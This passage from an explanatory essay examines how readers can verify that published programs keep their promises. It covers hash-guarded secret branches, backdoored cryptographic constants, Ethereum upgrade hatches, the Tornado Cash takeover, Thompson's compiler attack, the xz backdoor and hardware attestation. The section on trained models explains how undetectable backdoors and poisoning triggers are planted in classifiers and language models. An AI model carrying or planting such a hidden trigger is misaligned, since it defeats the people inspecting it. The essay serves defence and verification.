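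ICCT (2016), a research group on clean transport, explains that US rules require manufacturers to give the regulator a list of every auxiliary emission control, with a justification for each one and the quantities it senses. Volkswagen sold its cars under this rule, so the rule does not stop a manufacturer who is willing to lie. It becomes much stronger when readers have the program, because they can compare the list with the code. They can also look for inputs that the program has no obvious use for, such as the angle of the steering wheel in a routine that controls exhaust, or the number of messages received in a program that guards a deposit.

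### A branch that no one can assess

Volkswagen had to hide its trigger because anyone who understood it would have objected. An author can also leave a trigger in full view and still keep readers from learning whether it will ever fire. Here is the deposit program with one more branch:

```
when a message arrives:
    if settled: ignore the message
    else if sha256(text) == 0x9b1f...e07c:
        send 100 units to AUTHOR
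        settled = true
    else if day < 30 and sender == MONITOR and text == "breach":
        ... (the rest as before)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with 256-bit results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given result. Trying texts at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A billion computers each trying a billion texts a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years.

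The author may have produced the constant by choosing a secret phrase and computing its hash, in which case the author can take back the deposit at any time by sending the phrase. Or the author may have typed 64 random digits, in which case nobody can trigger the branch. Both methods produce the same kind of program, and the two programs would be identical if the digits happened to match. Only the author's knowledge differs, and readers can't determine that from the text, however much reading, testing or computing they do.

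This obstacle differs from the one Rice's theorem describes. The branch is short, has no loops and does exactly what it appears to do, but the reader still can't tell whether the deposit is safe.

So the reader should assume the author can open the branch, and refuse to rely on the program until the author removes it. An honest author loses nothing by removing it, since a branch that nobody can open does nothing. DupocBot would also refuse, because it would find no proof that the author cannot get the money out early.

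The reader can safely accept some hashes. Suppose the neighbour wants to be able to release the firm from its promise before day 30. The neighbour can choose a secret phrase and give the firm only the phrase's hash to put into the program. The same branch is then harmless to the neighbour, who holds the phrase and has no reason to use it against their own interest. Whether a constant is acceptable depends on where it came from, which the reader has to learn from something other than the code.

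### Constants with no explanation

Cryptographic standards contain many fixed numbers, and everyone who uses a standard is a reader in this sense. People suspected for years that the National Security Agency (NSA) had chosen the numbers in two US standards to give itself a way in. They turned out to be right about one standard and wrong about the other.

The first was Dual_EC, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, which here is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible on a well-chosen curve. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. At each step:

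1. The generator computes the point s·Q and outputs most of the digits of its first coordinate.
2. It computes s·P and uses the first coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = e·Q. Given the output, that person can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits and recover s·Q. Multiplying by e gives e·s·Q, which equals s·P and reveals the next secret number. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator produces.

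Anyone who chooses the two points can easily get such an e by choosing Q and e first and then calculating P. Someone who chose both points at random would not have it. As with the hash, readers can't tell from the published numbers which happened. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the problem in 2007, but NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after leaked NSA documents had all but confirmed suspicions of a backdoor. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted one.

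The other case concerns the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 for digital signatures. For each curve, a hash function turns a starting number, called a seed, into one of the curve's parameters. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes how supporters of a rival system had already accused the NSA, in the early 1990s, of hiding a back door in its signature method.

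The hash made cheating much harder than with Dual_EC, because the NSA could not pick a weak curve and then calculate its seed. It would have had to try one seed after another until the hash produced a curve with a weakness that nobody else knew about. How much damage it could have done depends on how many seeds it was free to try. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves with 2⁷⁰ possible choices, or 70 bits of freedom.

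The seeds turned out to be ordinary. The best account of their origin had been an NSA employee's recollection of hashing a joke about a pay rise, until Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced them to timestamps. Someone had started a common random number generator with the current time, taken its output 20 bytes at a time, and tried each piece as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The seed of P-256, the most widely used curve, is the 1,842nd piece the generator produces when started with 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

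*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) confirmed this with a separate program that reproduces the seeds. It also calculated how much room the method leaves for cheating. If the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it had about a billion choices, or 30 bits. Bernstein and Lange's technique needs roughly a trillion times as many.

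About half of the valid seeds that the generator produces never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the selection. The allowance of 16 curves is meant to account for that selection.

The result rules out a planted weakness of this kind, but a curve can still be weak by accident. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased AI models had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems, but they said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so no author put them there.

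A sentence of explanation could have prevented the suspicion about the curves, which took 26 years to clear. Authors often explain their constants by deriving them from familiar numbers they could not have influenced, such as the digits of π. This works less well than it seems, because the author still chooses among π, e and the square root of 2, among several hash functions, and among ways of turning digits into a curve. Together, these choices give thousands of candidates, each with an innocent explanation. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models this situation, in which an authority may publish any curve that passes a test of public acceptability and uses whatever freedom the test leaves. A reader should therefore ask how many other constants the same author could have explained equally well.

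### When the program is a trained model

Suppose a bank promises to decide loan applications with a particular machine-learning model and publishes the model. The program consists mostly of numbers learned in training, possibly millions of them, and no one can explain them individually. An author who wants to favour certain applicants has far more room to hide a trigger there than in ten lines of code.

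In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved how well an author can hide a backdoor. In their setting, a trainer is supposed to produce an honest classifier, a program that answers yes or no. A dishonest trainer instead produces a classifier with a backdoor and a secret key, which lets the trainer flip the answer for any input by changing the input slightly. In a loan application, the change might affect only the last few digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one.

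Their two main theorems differ in what the reader is allowed to see.

| | Reader can only query the model | Reader sees every number in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | any | two kinds of simple network with random features |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems (or, for the second kind, a problem about finding hidden patterns in random data) are hard |
| Can others copy the trick after seeing it used? | no | yes |

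A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and almost all cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The construction that needs only this assumption is a stronger form of the hash-guarded branch. The trainer adds a part to the model that reads each input as a message followed by a digital signature, and sets the model's output if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so even a reader who has the model's full description cannot find an input on which it differs from the honest model. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the added part, so such a reader may be able to recognise it and reject the model, as with the branch in the deposit program.

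The second construction leaves nothing to recognise. It applies to a network that computes

sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input. The lists of numbers gᵢ are random, the bᵢ are random shifts, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer follows the training procedure exactly, on the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Each gᵢ is chosen so that adding the secret key to any input shifts the cosine by about half a turn. Half a turn reverses a cosine's sign, so every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

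An efficient algorithm that lacks the key can't tell these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers unless it can solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe to be hard. Much of the new cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. The flaws in the December statement don't affect NIST's standards for that cryptography. A reader could inspect the network, the training data and the random numbers without learning whether a backdoor exists.

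The result covers only small networks with one hidden layer, whereas a modern language model has many layers and training adjusts all of them. Also, anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can obtain the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. This would matter to a trainer who planned to sell favours for years, but much less to an author who needs to break one promise once.

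If readers can't detect a backdoor, they can try to prevent or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with other parties, and then demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure. This works when the trainer provides only computing power, but not when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise in designing the procedure. Another defence is to average the model's answers over many slightly altered versions of each input. This disables any backdoor triggered by changes smaller than the alterations, but a trainer who knows their size can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. A little further training may not help either, since the researchers prove that adding one layer to any network can make it immune to change by standard further training.

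Many attacks on language models work by poisoning, which means adding examples with chosen answers to the training data so that the model learns to react to a trigger. In October 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a result that favours the defence against these attacks. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and obtain a recogniser too, so the model cannot learn a trigger that is too hard for that defender to learn.

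Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave consistent results. The attack worked when the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the text, but the defender could also reconstruct the trigger. When the secret was a cryptographically hard pattern, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This is of limited use to the reader of a commitment program. The theorem applies only to an attacker whose sole influence on the model is through the labels of training examples, and an author who publishes a model is not restricted in this way. Kaneko points to three constructions that the theorem does not cover for this reason: Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, which tampers with randomness, a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that writes the trigger directly into a language model's weights, and 2025 work by Christiano and colleagues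 on attackers who choose the model's function themselves. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and the reader may have none until the promise is first broken.

### Hatches in plain view

A hidden trigger requires the author to foresee the circumstances in which breaking the promise will be attractive, but an escape hatch does not.

On Ethereum, a contract's code normally stays fixed after publication, so authors who want to change it later use two contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the money and the data. The second holds the rules. Ethereum has an instruction, `delegatecall`, with which the proxy runs the second contract's code on its own money and data. The deposit would then look like this:

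```
hold 100 units from AUTHOR
rules = address of the deposit program
when a message arrives:
    if sender == ADMIN and text == "use new rules at X":
        rules = X
    else:
        run the code at address rules on my own money and data
```

`ADMIN` is an account, and whoever has its private key can replace the rules. Even if a reader has proved that the deposit program at the first address is flawless, the administrator can point the proxy at a program with a single line that pays the author. If the firm holds the key, the neighbour has only the firm's word, just as they would without a program.

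Such arrangements are common. Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022), in *Not So Immutable*, counted 8,225 distinct upgradeable proxy contracts on Ethereum. A single ordinary account controlled upgrades in about half of them, and wallets that need signatures from several people controlled another 14% or so.

A pause function lets the administrator stop the program for a while and gives no power over the money, but the power to delay is enough to escape any promise that has a deadline. In the deposit program, it would be one line at the top: `if paused: ignore the message`. Suppose the firm holds the switch. It pauses the program on day 10 and reopens the plant. The monitor reports the breach, and the program ignores the message. On day 30 the firm ends the pause, sends a message and collects its 100 units. The simplest repair is to stop the clock during a pause, so that ten days of pause move the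 deadline from day 30 to day 40, and to let the monitor send the report again.

An author can also leave such powers out of the program's formal description, so that a correct proof does not cover them. A later section discusses this.

### The Tornado Cash takeover

Tornado Cash is an Ethereum service that mixes users' funds to obscure where they came from. In 2023 it had no single administrator. Holders of its token, TORN, could lock their tokens in a governance contract and vote on proposals. A successful proposal could change almost anything, including the governance contract itself.

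Each proposal was a contract. Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash governance attack* explains that a proposal's author had to publish its source code, and that after a successful vote anyone could have the governance contract run the proposal by `delegatecall`. A proposal therefore acted with the full power of the governance contract. The voters were the readers, and the address they approved was supposed to identify the code they had read.

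The attack in May 2023 went as follows:

1. The attacker created a number of accounts and locked zero tokens for each in the governance contract. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports that people noticed this, saw nothing come of it and dismissed it as a failed attack.
2. The attacker submitted a proposal to penalise relayers (operators who pass on users' transactions) for cheating. The description claimed that it used the same logic as an earlier proposal that voters had accepted. As 0xvj (2023) describes, the code had one addition, a function named `emergencyStop` that made the contract delete itself.
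3. The voters approved the proposal.
4. The attacker called `emergencyStop`, and the approved contract disappeared from its address.
5. The attacker published a different contract at the same address.
6. The governance contract ran the new code, which credited the attacker's accounts with enough votes to outnumber everyone else.

The attacker had to combine two instructions to put new code at an old address, which should have been impossible. `CREATE` calculates a new contract's address from its creator's address and the number of contracts the creator has already made. That number goes up with each new contract, so the address changes. `CREATE2` instead uses the creator's address, a number the creator chooses and the new contract's code, so different code gets a different address.

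The attacker first used `CREATE2` to make an intermediate contract, which used `CREATE` to make the proposal. Both contracts could delete themselves, and deleting the intermediate contract erased its count of the contracts it had created. The attacker could then rebuild it with the same code at its old address, and its first `CREATE` would produce the old proposal address again. That address doesn't depend on the new contract's code, so the attacker could put different code there.

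The takeover gave the attacker complete control over governance, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), and the attacker withdrew locked tokens and sold many of them. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that TORN lost more than 36% of its value. The attacker then proposed to hand control back. Fortune (2023) put the losses at more than $1 million by the time that proposal passed, on the Friday after the attack.

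A voter who compared the proposal with its predecessor line by line would have found `emergencyStop`, but the name suggests a safety feature, and deleting a proposal seems only to limit what it can do. To see the danger, the voter also had to look at how the attacker had published the contract. OpenZeppelin (2023) likewise advised reviewers to watch for self-destruct functions in combination with contracts that publish other contracts. The governance contract could also have stopped the attack without an alert reviewer, by recording a hash of the proposal's code before the vote and checking it against the code at that address before running that code.

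Ethereum closed this route in March 2024 with a change called EIP-6780. A self-destruct instruction now deletes a contract only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. Otherwise it sends away the contract's money and leaves the code in place. A vote takes days, so a proposal that voters have had time to read can no longer disappear from its address. The change did not affect proxies, so a proposal that passes some of its work to a second contract still depends on whoever can change that contract.

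### Why readers accept hatches, and how to limit them

Readers often want a hatch because honest authors make mistakes. OpenZeppelin also describes an April 2023 theft of more than $11 million from an outdated product of the firm Yearn, made possible by a contract that referred to the wrong token. If no one can change a contract, a mistake like this stays in it until someone exploits it. The ten-line deposit has a mistake too, since a breach that the monitor reports on day 30 triggers the refund. Both the firm and the neighbour might be glad to fix that in week two. In the Tornado Cash case, the governance system that let the attacker in was also the means of restoring control.

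Emergencies are another reason to include a way out. The US definition of a defeat device exempts controls that protect the engine from damage or apply only to emergency vehicles. These exemptions are a kind of hatch, but the rule lists the circumstances in advance, and nobody can use an exemption just because keeping the promise has become expensive.

The usual way to limit a hatch is to impose a delay, as two of the contest entries only pretended to do, so that users can withdraw their money before a change takes effect. But the neighbour in the deposit example has nothing to withdraw. If the neighbour has already turned down another deal because of the firm's promise, a week's warning that the promise will lapse is of little use. The delay has to be compared with the length of the promise. With a 30-day delay on a 30-day deposit, no change announced after the start can take effect in time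 to help the firm, but the firm can't repair a bug in time either.

Sharing control among several people avoids that trade-off. The firm, the neighbour and an arbitrator could each hold a key, with any two needed for a change. The two parties could then fix the date bug within an hour, and neither could alter the deposit alone. The firm could still get out with the arbitrator's help, so the neighbour has to trust the arbitrator about as much as the monitor. Requiring both the firm's key and the neighbour's for every change removes that risk, but it lets either of them block a repair that would cost them money.

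Counting keys is not enough to judge such an arrangement, because one person can create any number of blockchain accounts, each with its own key. A contract that requires three signatures out of five offers no protection if the author controls three of the accounts. The reader can see the account numbers in the code but has to find out elsewhere who controls them.

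## Is the program that runs the one that was read?

A reader who has found out who holds every key still has only the source code. The executable moves the money. It is a file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code, and hardly anyone can read it. The firm in the deposit example could publish its ten lines and install an executable made from different code.

The neighbour can catch this crude swap by compiling the ten lines and comparing the result, byte by byte, with the program the firm installed. On Ethereum anyone can do this, because the executable form of every contract is public. But the comparison relies on the neighbour's compiler, which is also a program that somebody wrote.

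### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how to corrupt a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code. The attack builds on two harmless tricks.

A program can be written to print its own source code. One such program contains a list of characters that spells out the rest of its text, and it prints this list twice, first as numbers and then as ordinary text. Thompson noted that such a program can carry any amount of extra code, which it reproduces along with the rest.

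The other is a compiler that knows something its source no longer shows. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. Suppose they want C to accept `\v` as a way of writing the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't understand `\v` yet, so the change takes two rounds:

```
round 1:   if the next character is 'v', return 11
round 2:   if the next character is 'v', return '\v'
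```

After the first round, the compiler's executable translates `\v` to 11. It can then compile the second version, whose source defines `\v` only as `\v`, and the new executable still translates it to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each executable copies it into the next.

Thompson used the same method to pass on a back door. In outline, the corrupted compiler worked like this:

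```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        make it accept Thompson's password as well
    if source is this compiler:
        insert both of these tests into the result
    translate everything else as usual
```

The first test let Thompson log in as any user of a system whose login program came from this compiler. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed that test, so he added a second, which used the self-reproducing trick to copy both tests into every new compiler. Once he had compiled this version and installed the executable, he could remove the tests from the source. From then on, anyone who recompiled the clean source got a corrupted compiler.

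In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code, which is only about a hundred lines long, and published it with an explanation. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that the group never detected it. Thompson had also corrupted the disassembler, the tool the group would have used to look at the machine instructions.

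Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report on Multics, an early time-sharing system, but could not find the reference. The report was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They pointed out that a back door planted directly in an executable disappears when someone recompiles the system, but one planted in the compiler survives. They thought a compiler back door was practical and expected its cost to be trivial for a foreign intelligence service. They also planted a simpler back door, opened by a 72-bit password, in the compiled code of Multics.

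A compiler corrupted in this way could recognise the deposit program and add a branch that pays the author on receipt of a secret phrase, without changing the ten lines of flawless source code. If the neighbour compiled those lines with the same compiler, the result would match the installed program exactly, because both would contain the branch. Reading the compiler's source wouldn't expose the corruption either.

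The firm would have to get its corrupted compiler onto the neighbour's computer, which is much harder than writing a misleading ten-line program. The compiler must also recognise its targets reliably, and a crude test might miss a program if the neighbour rearranged its source without changing its meaning. Wheeler warns against relying on such failures, since an attacker can include many tests and needs only one to work.

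Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code "will protect you from using untrusted code". Reading the source can't reveal the attack, because the attack leaves no trace there, but a reader who has the source can also compile it with a different compiler.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details, proved that it works and tested it. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is:

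```
A = the suspect compiler's executable
S = the source code that A supposedly came from
T = a compiler from a different origin

stage1 = the result of compiling S with T
stage2 = the result of compiling S with stage1
pass if stage2 and A are identical, bit for bit
```

The executables `stage1` and A will almost certainly differ, because T has its own way of translating C into machine instructions. But if A is honest, both are correct translations of S, so they produce the same output from the same source. Compiling S with `stage1` produces `stage2`, and compiling S with an honest A reproduces A, so `stage2` and A must match.

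If A contains Thompson's attack, it has code with no counterpart in S. T shouldn't add that code to `stage1`, so `stage2` won't have it either and the comparison with A will fail. If an older version of the compiler built A, the first step uses that version's source instead.

The test depends on several assumptions:

- T does not contain the same attack. It may be slow, and may even be malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the result.
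- Compilation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output.
- The source is complete, including any libraries and settings that end up in the executable.
- T handles the language of S correctly, including any unofficial extensions that S uses.
- The computer that runs the test is honest, and the copy of A that goes into it is the copy people use.

Wheeler used automated proof software to show that A corresponds to S if the assumptions hold and the outputs match. In practice, the method exposed a small Lisp compiler that other researchers had deliberately corrupted, and it cleared a version of GCC, a very large C compiler.

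The GCC test shows how much work it can take to meet the assumptions. Wheeler chose Intel's compiler as T because it seemed fairly reliable and supported many of GCC's unofficial extensions to C. It also came from a separate company that was unlikely to have copied GCC's code, so a shared back door was less likely. Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer versions of GCC, so Wheeler tested version 3.0.4. The first comparison failed, and it took a long search to find the cause. GCC's build procedure had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it as documented, so the result mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the procedure, the outputs matched bit for bit.

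A mismatch proves only that one of the assumptions is false, and the reader has to find out which. A match is much more informative, because to pass the test an attacker must put the same attack into every compiler that a checker might use as T. Wheeler suggests that some checkers keep their choice of T secret.

This refutes the strongest reading of Thompson's conclusion, because readers can now confirm that a compiler matches its source. They still have to read that source, which is subject to all the same problems of underhanded code and hidden triggers.

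### Builds that anyone can repeat

Most readers will never test a compiler, but they can still check the firm's executable if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields exactly the same executable. Several people can compile the program independently and compare results. If the firm's executable matches everyone else's, the firm didn't add anything while compiling.

The usual obstacles are build tools that insert the date, the time zone or a folder name into the output, or that process files in whatever order the disk returns them. The Reproducible Builds project has spent more than a decade removing such differences, and the results vary widely. The Debian figure below comes from Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, the Nix and Docker figures from a February report by Reproducible Builds (2026), and the Python figures from a July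 report by Reproducible Builds (2026).

| Software | Share that rebuilt identically |
|---|---|
| Debian, a Linux distribution (packages for the next release) | over 98% |
| Nix, a collection of more than 80,000 packages | over 90% |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4% with one rebuilding tool, 19.1% with another |
| Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs | 2.7% of those that built at all, or 21.3% with adjusted settings |

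Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that reproducibility was now compulsory. Debian's software keeps a new package out of the next release if others can't reproduce it, and blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible.

The low figures for Python don't mean that most packages are suspect. Jens Dietrich and colleagues, who did the study, built a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. It found that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from matching source were equivalent to the published versions. Relying on this tool enlarges the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a check to be reliable. A trivial program can compare two files byte by byte, but a tool that decides which differences matter could be wrong.

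Reproducibility also decays, which matters for promises that last for years. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and most of the failures occurred because a required component was no longer available. Of those that did build, 94% were still identical. It is therefore safer for a reader to do the comparison at the start and keep copies of the compiler and every component.

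A newer technique lets the reader check a cryptographic proof instead of rebuilding the program. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus run the compiler inside a special virtual machine, which produces both the executable and a proof that this compiler made it from this source.

None of these techniques exposes a corrupted compiler by itself. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they all reproduce the same back door, and a proof of compilation would show only that this compiler produced the program. The reader needs either Wheeler's test or a compiler with a known history.

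### Growing a system from a few hundred bytes

Every compiler executable came from an earlier one, so Thompson's attack could in principle date back decades. Linux distributions normally start from a set of ready-made executables that nobody examines. The developers of the Guix distribution, who set out to change this, put the set at about 250 megabytes and describe auditing it as next to impossible.

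*The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) announced that Guix had replaced most of the precompiled binaries it builds from with a program of 357 bytes. The program, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. If the source has `58`, the output has the byte 58, which is a machine instruction. Comments in the source explain each instruction. A patient person can check all 357 bytes against the source by hand.

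From there, each tool builds a slightly more capable one. The tiny program compiles a version that also handles labels, and a few steps later the chain produces a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler leads to TinyCC, a simple C compiler, then to versions of GCC from past decades, and finally to modern software. When Guix announced the change, more than 22,000 packages descended from the 357 bytes.

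Gaps remained because Guix still used a 25-megabyte program to direct the first steps and ran the whole build on an existing Linux kernel. Another project has since removed the need for an existing kernel by starting the computer from a similarly tiny program, which first builds a simple kernel. Neither approach checks the processor. A later section discusses designers who choose old processors because people can inspect them.

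Building a compiler up from a tiny seed is one defence against Thompson's attack. StageX, a project that starts from 181 bytes, calls it the only defence in its *bootstrapping journey*, but Wheeler's test is another. The two work well together, because a compiler built from a seed makes an excellent trusted compiler (T) for Wheeler's test.

Such projects can give good evidence even to people who compile nothing, if several groups with no reason to collude start from different seeds and arrive at identical executables. Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler pnut makes this easier, because it can start from any standard Unix command shell, and many people have written such shells independently. In *Very cool*, paulj (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, objects that these projects prove Thompson right that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves, since most people lack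 the skill or time to build a system from nothing. But they don't each have to build one if they can compare the results of independent groups.

### The files that nobody had reviewed

Rebuilding a program shows that an executable came from certain source files, but not that reviewers had read them. An attacker exploited this gap in 2024.

An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a file-compression program, and became one of its maintainers. The program's library, liblzma, is loaded by the remote-login software of several Linux distributions. On 29 March 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) revealed that two recent versions of xz contained a back door. Andres Freund, a database developer, found it while investigating why remote logins were using so much processing power.

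*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes how the back door's code sat in xz's public repository, disguised as test files. A line in a build script called `build-to-host.m4` extracted that code and linked it into the library. The line appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributions download, so anyone who read the repository would not have seen it.

Freund noted in a follow-up message that the build script inserted the back door only under conditions typical of building a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux software, so a developer who compiled xz privately would have got a clean library. The finished back door accepted only commands signed with the attacker's private key, much like the hash-guarded branch in the deposit program.

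Reproducible builds would not have stopped this, because everyone who compiled the same archive would have obtained an identical copy of the back door. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes the same point. It also explains that the altered archive attracted no attention because developers of C programs often make release archives by hand and add generated files, so people expect some differences from the repository. The paper recommends making these archives reproducible too, so that anyone can derive them from the public code.

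For existing software, readers have to match each release with the right point in the repository's history. Yan Li and colleagues tried this with 2,984 Python packages. The usual method, which relies on version labels, worked for 85%. Auditing the rest would have meant reviewing more than 10 million changes. A tool that compares file contents reduced this to fewer than 65,000.

A perfect match would still have left the disguised test files in place. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes separating the stages of a build so that the stage that compiles the library cannot use test material. This would have kept the xz back door out even though nobody had recognised it.

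Readers can also examine the executable directly. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI models described the differences between compiled versions of liblzma from before and after the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign when using its own descriptions. The back door had been famous for more than a year by then, so the models' training data may have included accounts of it, and we can't infer from the experiment how they would do with a new one.

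For a ten-line contract, the neighbour can simply compile the exact text that the reviewers read and compare the result with the program that holds the deposit.

### A compiler that was wrong by accident

In July 2023 thieves took around $70 million from contracts whose source code was correct. They exploited a bug in the compiler, though nobody had tampered with it.

The bug concerned a well-known hazard on Ethereum. When a contract sends money to another contract, the recipient's code runs immediately and can call the sender again before the sender has finished. The deposit program has this weakness, because it sends the 100 units before it sets `settled` to true. The weakness is harmless there because no money is left in the contract after the payment. A contract that pools many people's money needs a lock that blocks new calls until the current one is complete.

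Vyper, a language for Ethereum contracts, lets programmers lock a group of functions by marking them with a shared name. While one function in the group is running, calls to any of the others should fail. Three versions of the compiler from 2021 gave each function its own lock instead, so a function still could not interrupt itself, but it could interrupt the others. Thieves used this flaw to steal from trading pools on the exchange Curve. They started a withdrawal and called the deposit function before it finished. The pools had not finished updating their records, so they credited the thieves with far too much.

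None of the methods described so far would have revealed the problem. Recompiling the source with the same compiler version would have produced the same faulty contract. Diverse double-compiling would have passed the compiler, because the mistake was in the compiler's own source and the compiler matched that source. A test that interrupted one function of the compiled contract with a call to another would have found the mistake. A proof that the compiler translates correctly, which a later section discusses, might also have found it.

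Vyper's developers had fixed the bug by the end of 2021, apparently without realising that contracts already in use were in danger. Those contracts kept the bug because their code could not change.

An author who wants a way out could exploit such a fault by writing flawless source and choosing a compiler version with a suitable bug, and could later blame the compiler's developers. The reader should therefore treat the exact compiler version as part of the published program, check it against the list of known bugs, and test the executable as well as the source.

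### When the program runs on the author's machine

On a public blockchain, many computers run each contract and anyone can look up its code. Other commitment programs run on a single machine owned by the author. The bank with the published loan model, for example, could use a different model, since applicants see only the answers.

Remote attestation tries to close this gap with hardware. Some processors can load a program into a protected area of memory and then sign a statement about what they loaded. A typical exchange goes as follows:

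1. The reader compiles the published program and computes the hash of the result.
2. The reader sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the bank can't answer with an old statement.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains this number, the hash of the program it has loaded, and a public key that the program has just created. It signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
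4. The reader checks the signature and compares the two hashes. From then on, the reader accepts only messages that come from the holder of the program's new key.

Step 1 works only if the build is reproducible, since otherwise the reader can't connect the hash with any source code. Without the key in step 3, the bank could use a machine running the published program to answer the challenge and a different machine to decide the loans.

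If attestation works, a distant reader learns that a genuine processor of a certain make loaded exactly this program and that the answers come from that program. The reader doesn't learn whether the program is any good or whether its inputs are true. The bank can also switch the machine off at any time, so attestation can't guarantee the promised action.

It also assumes that the signing key stays inside the chip. In 2025 several research groups published physical attacks on the server processors that Intel and AMD make for this purpose. They attached inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory and got around the memory's protection, and some recovered signing keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement about any program, whether or not it is running, and the reader's checks will all succeed. The manufacturers say their current designs do not protect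 against people with physical access to the machine.

This may be tolerable for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider, because the provider has little reason to attack its own machines and much to lose if customers find out. A commitment program is a harder case because its author may want to cheat, and an author who owns the machine has unlimited time alone with it. A signed statement from that machine deserves little more trust than the author's word. It deserves much more trust if someone who gains nothing from the broken promise houses the machine, or if several operators run the program on different makes of processor and the reader acts only when their results agree.

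## What if the code is honest but its inputs can be controlled?

Even if the published program is the one that runs, the firm in the deposit example can still escape its promise by bribing the monitor to keep quiet. It would pay up to 100 units for this, since that is what an honest report would cost it. (A firm that can change which account counts as `MONITOR` doesn't need a bribe, but that is an escape hatch.)

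The ten lines make this easy because they refund the firm if the monitor sends nothing, so cutting the monitor's internet connection works as well as a bribe. The parties could instead refund the firm only after the monitor confirms that the plant stayed shut, but then the neighbour would gain if the monitor sent nothing and would have the same reason to interfere.

In March 2026 a journalist ended up in the monitor's position without having agreed to it. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh on 10 March. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, more than $14 million had been bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that people who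 had bet on "no" pressed him to change the report to say that only debris had fallen. They circulated a forged email in which he agreed. One offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade him, and a man who spoke of losing $900,000 sent threats that mentioned Fabian's family. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats scared him enough to consider it.

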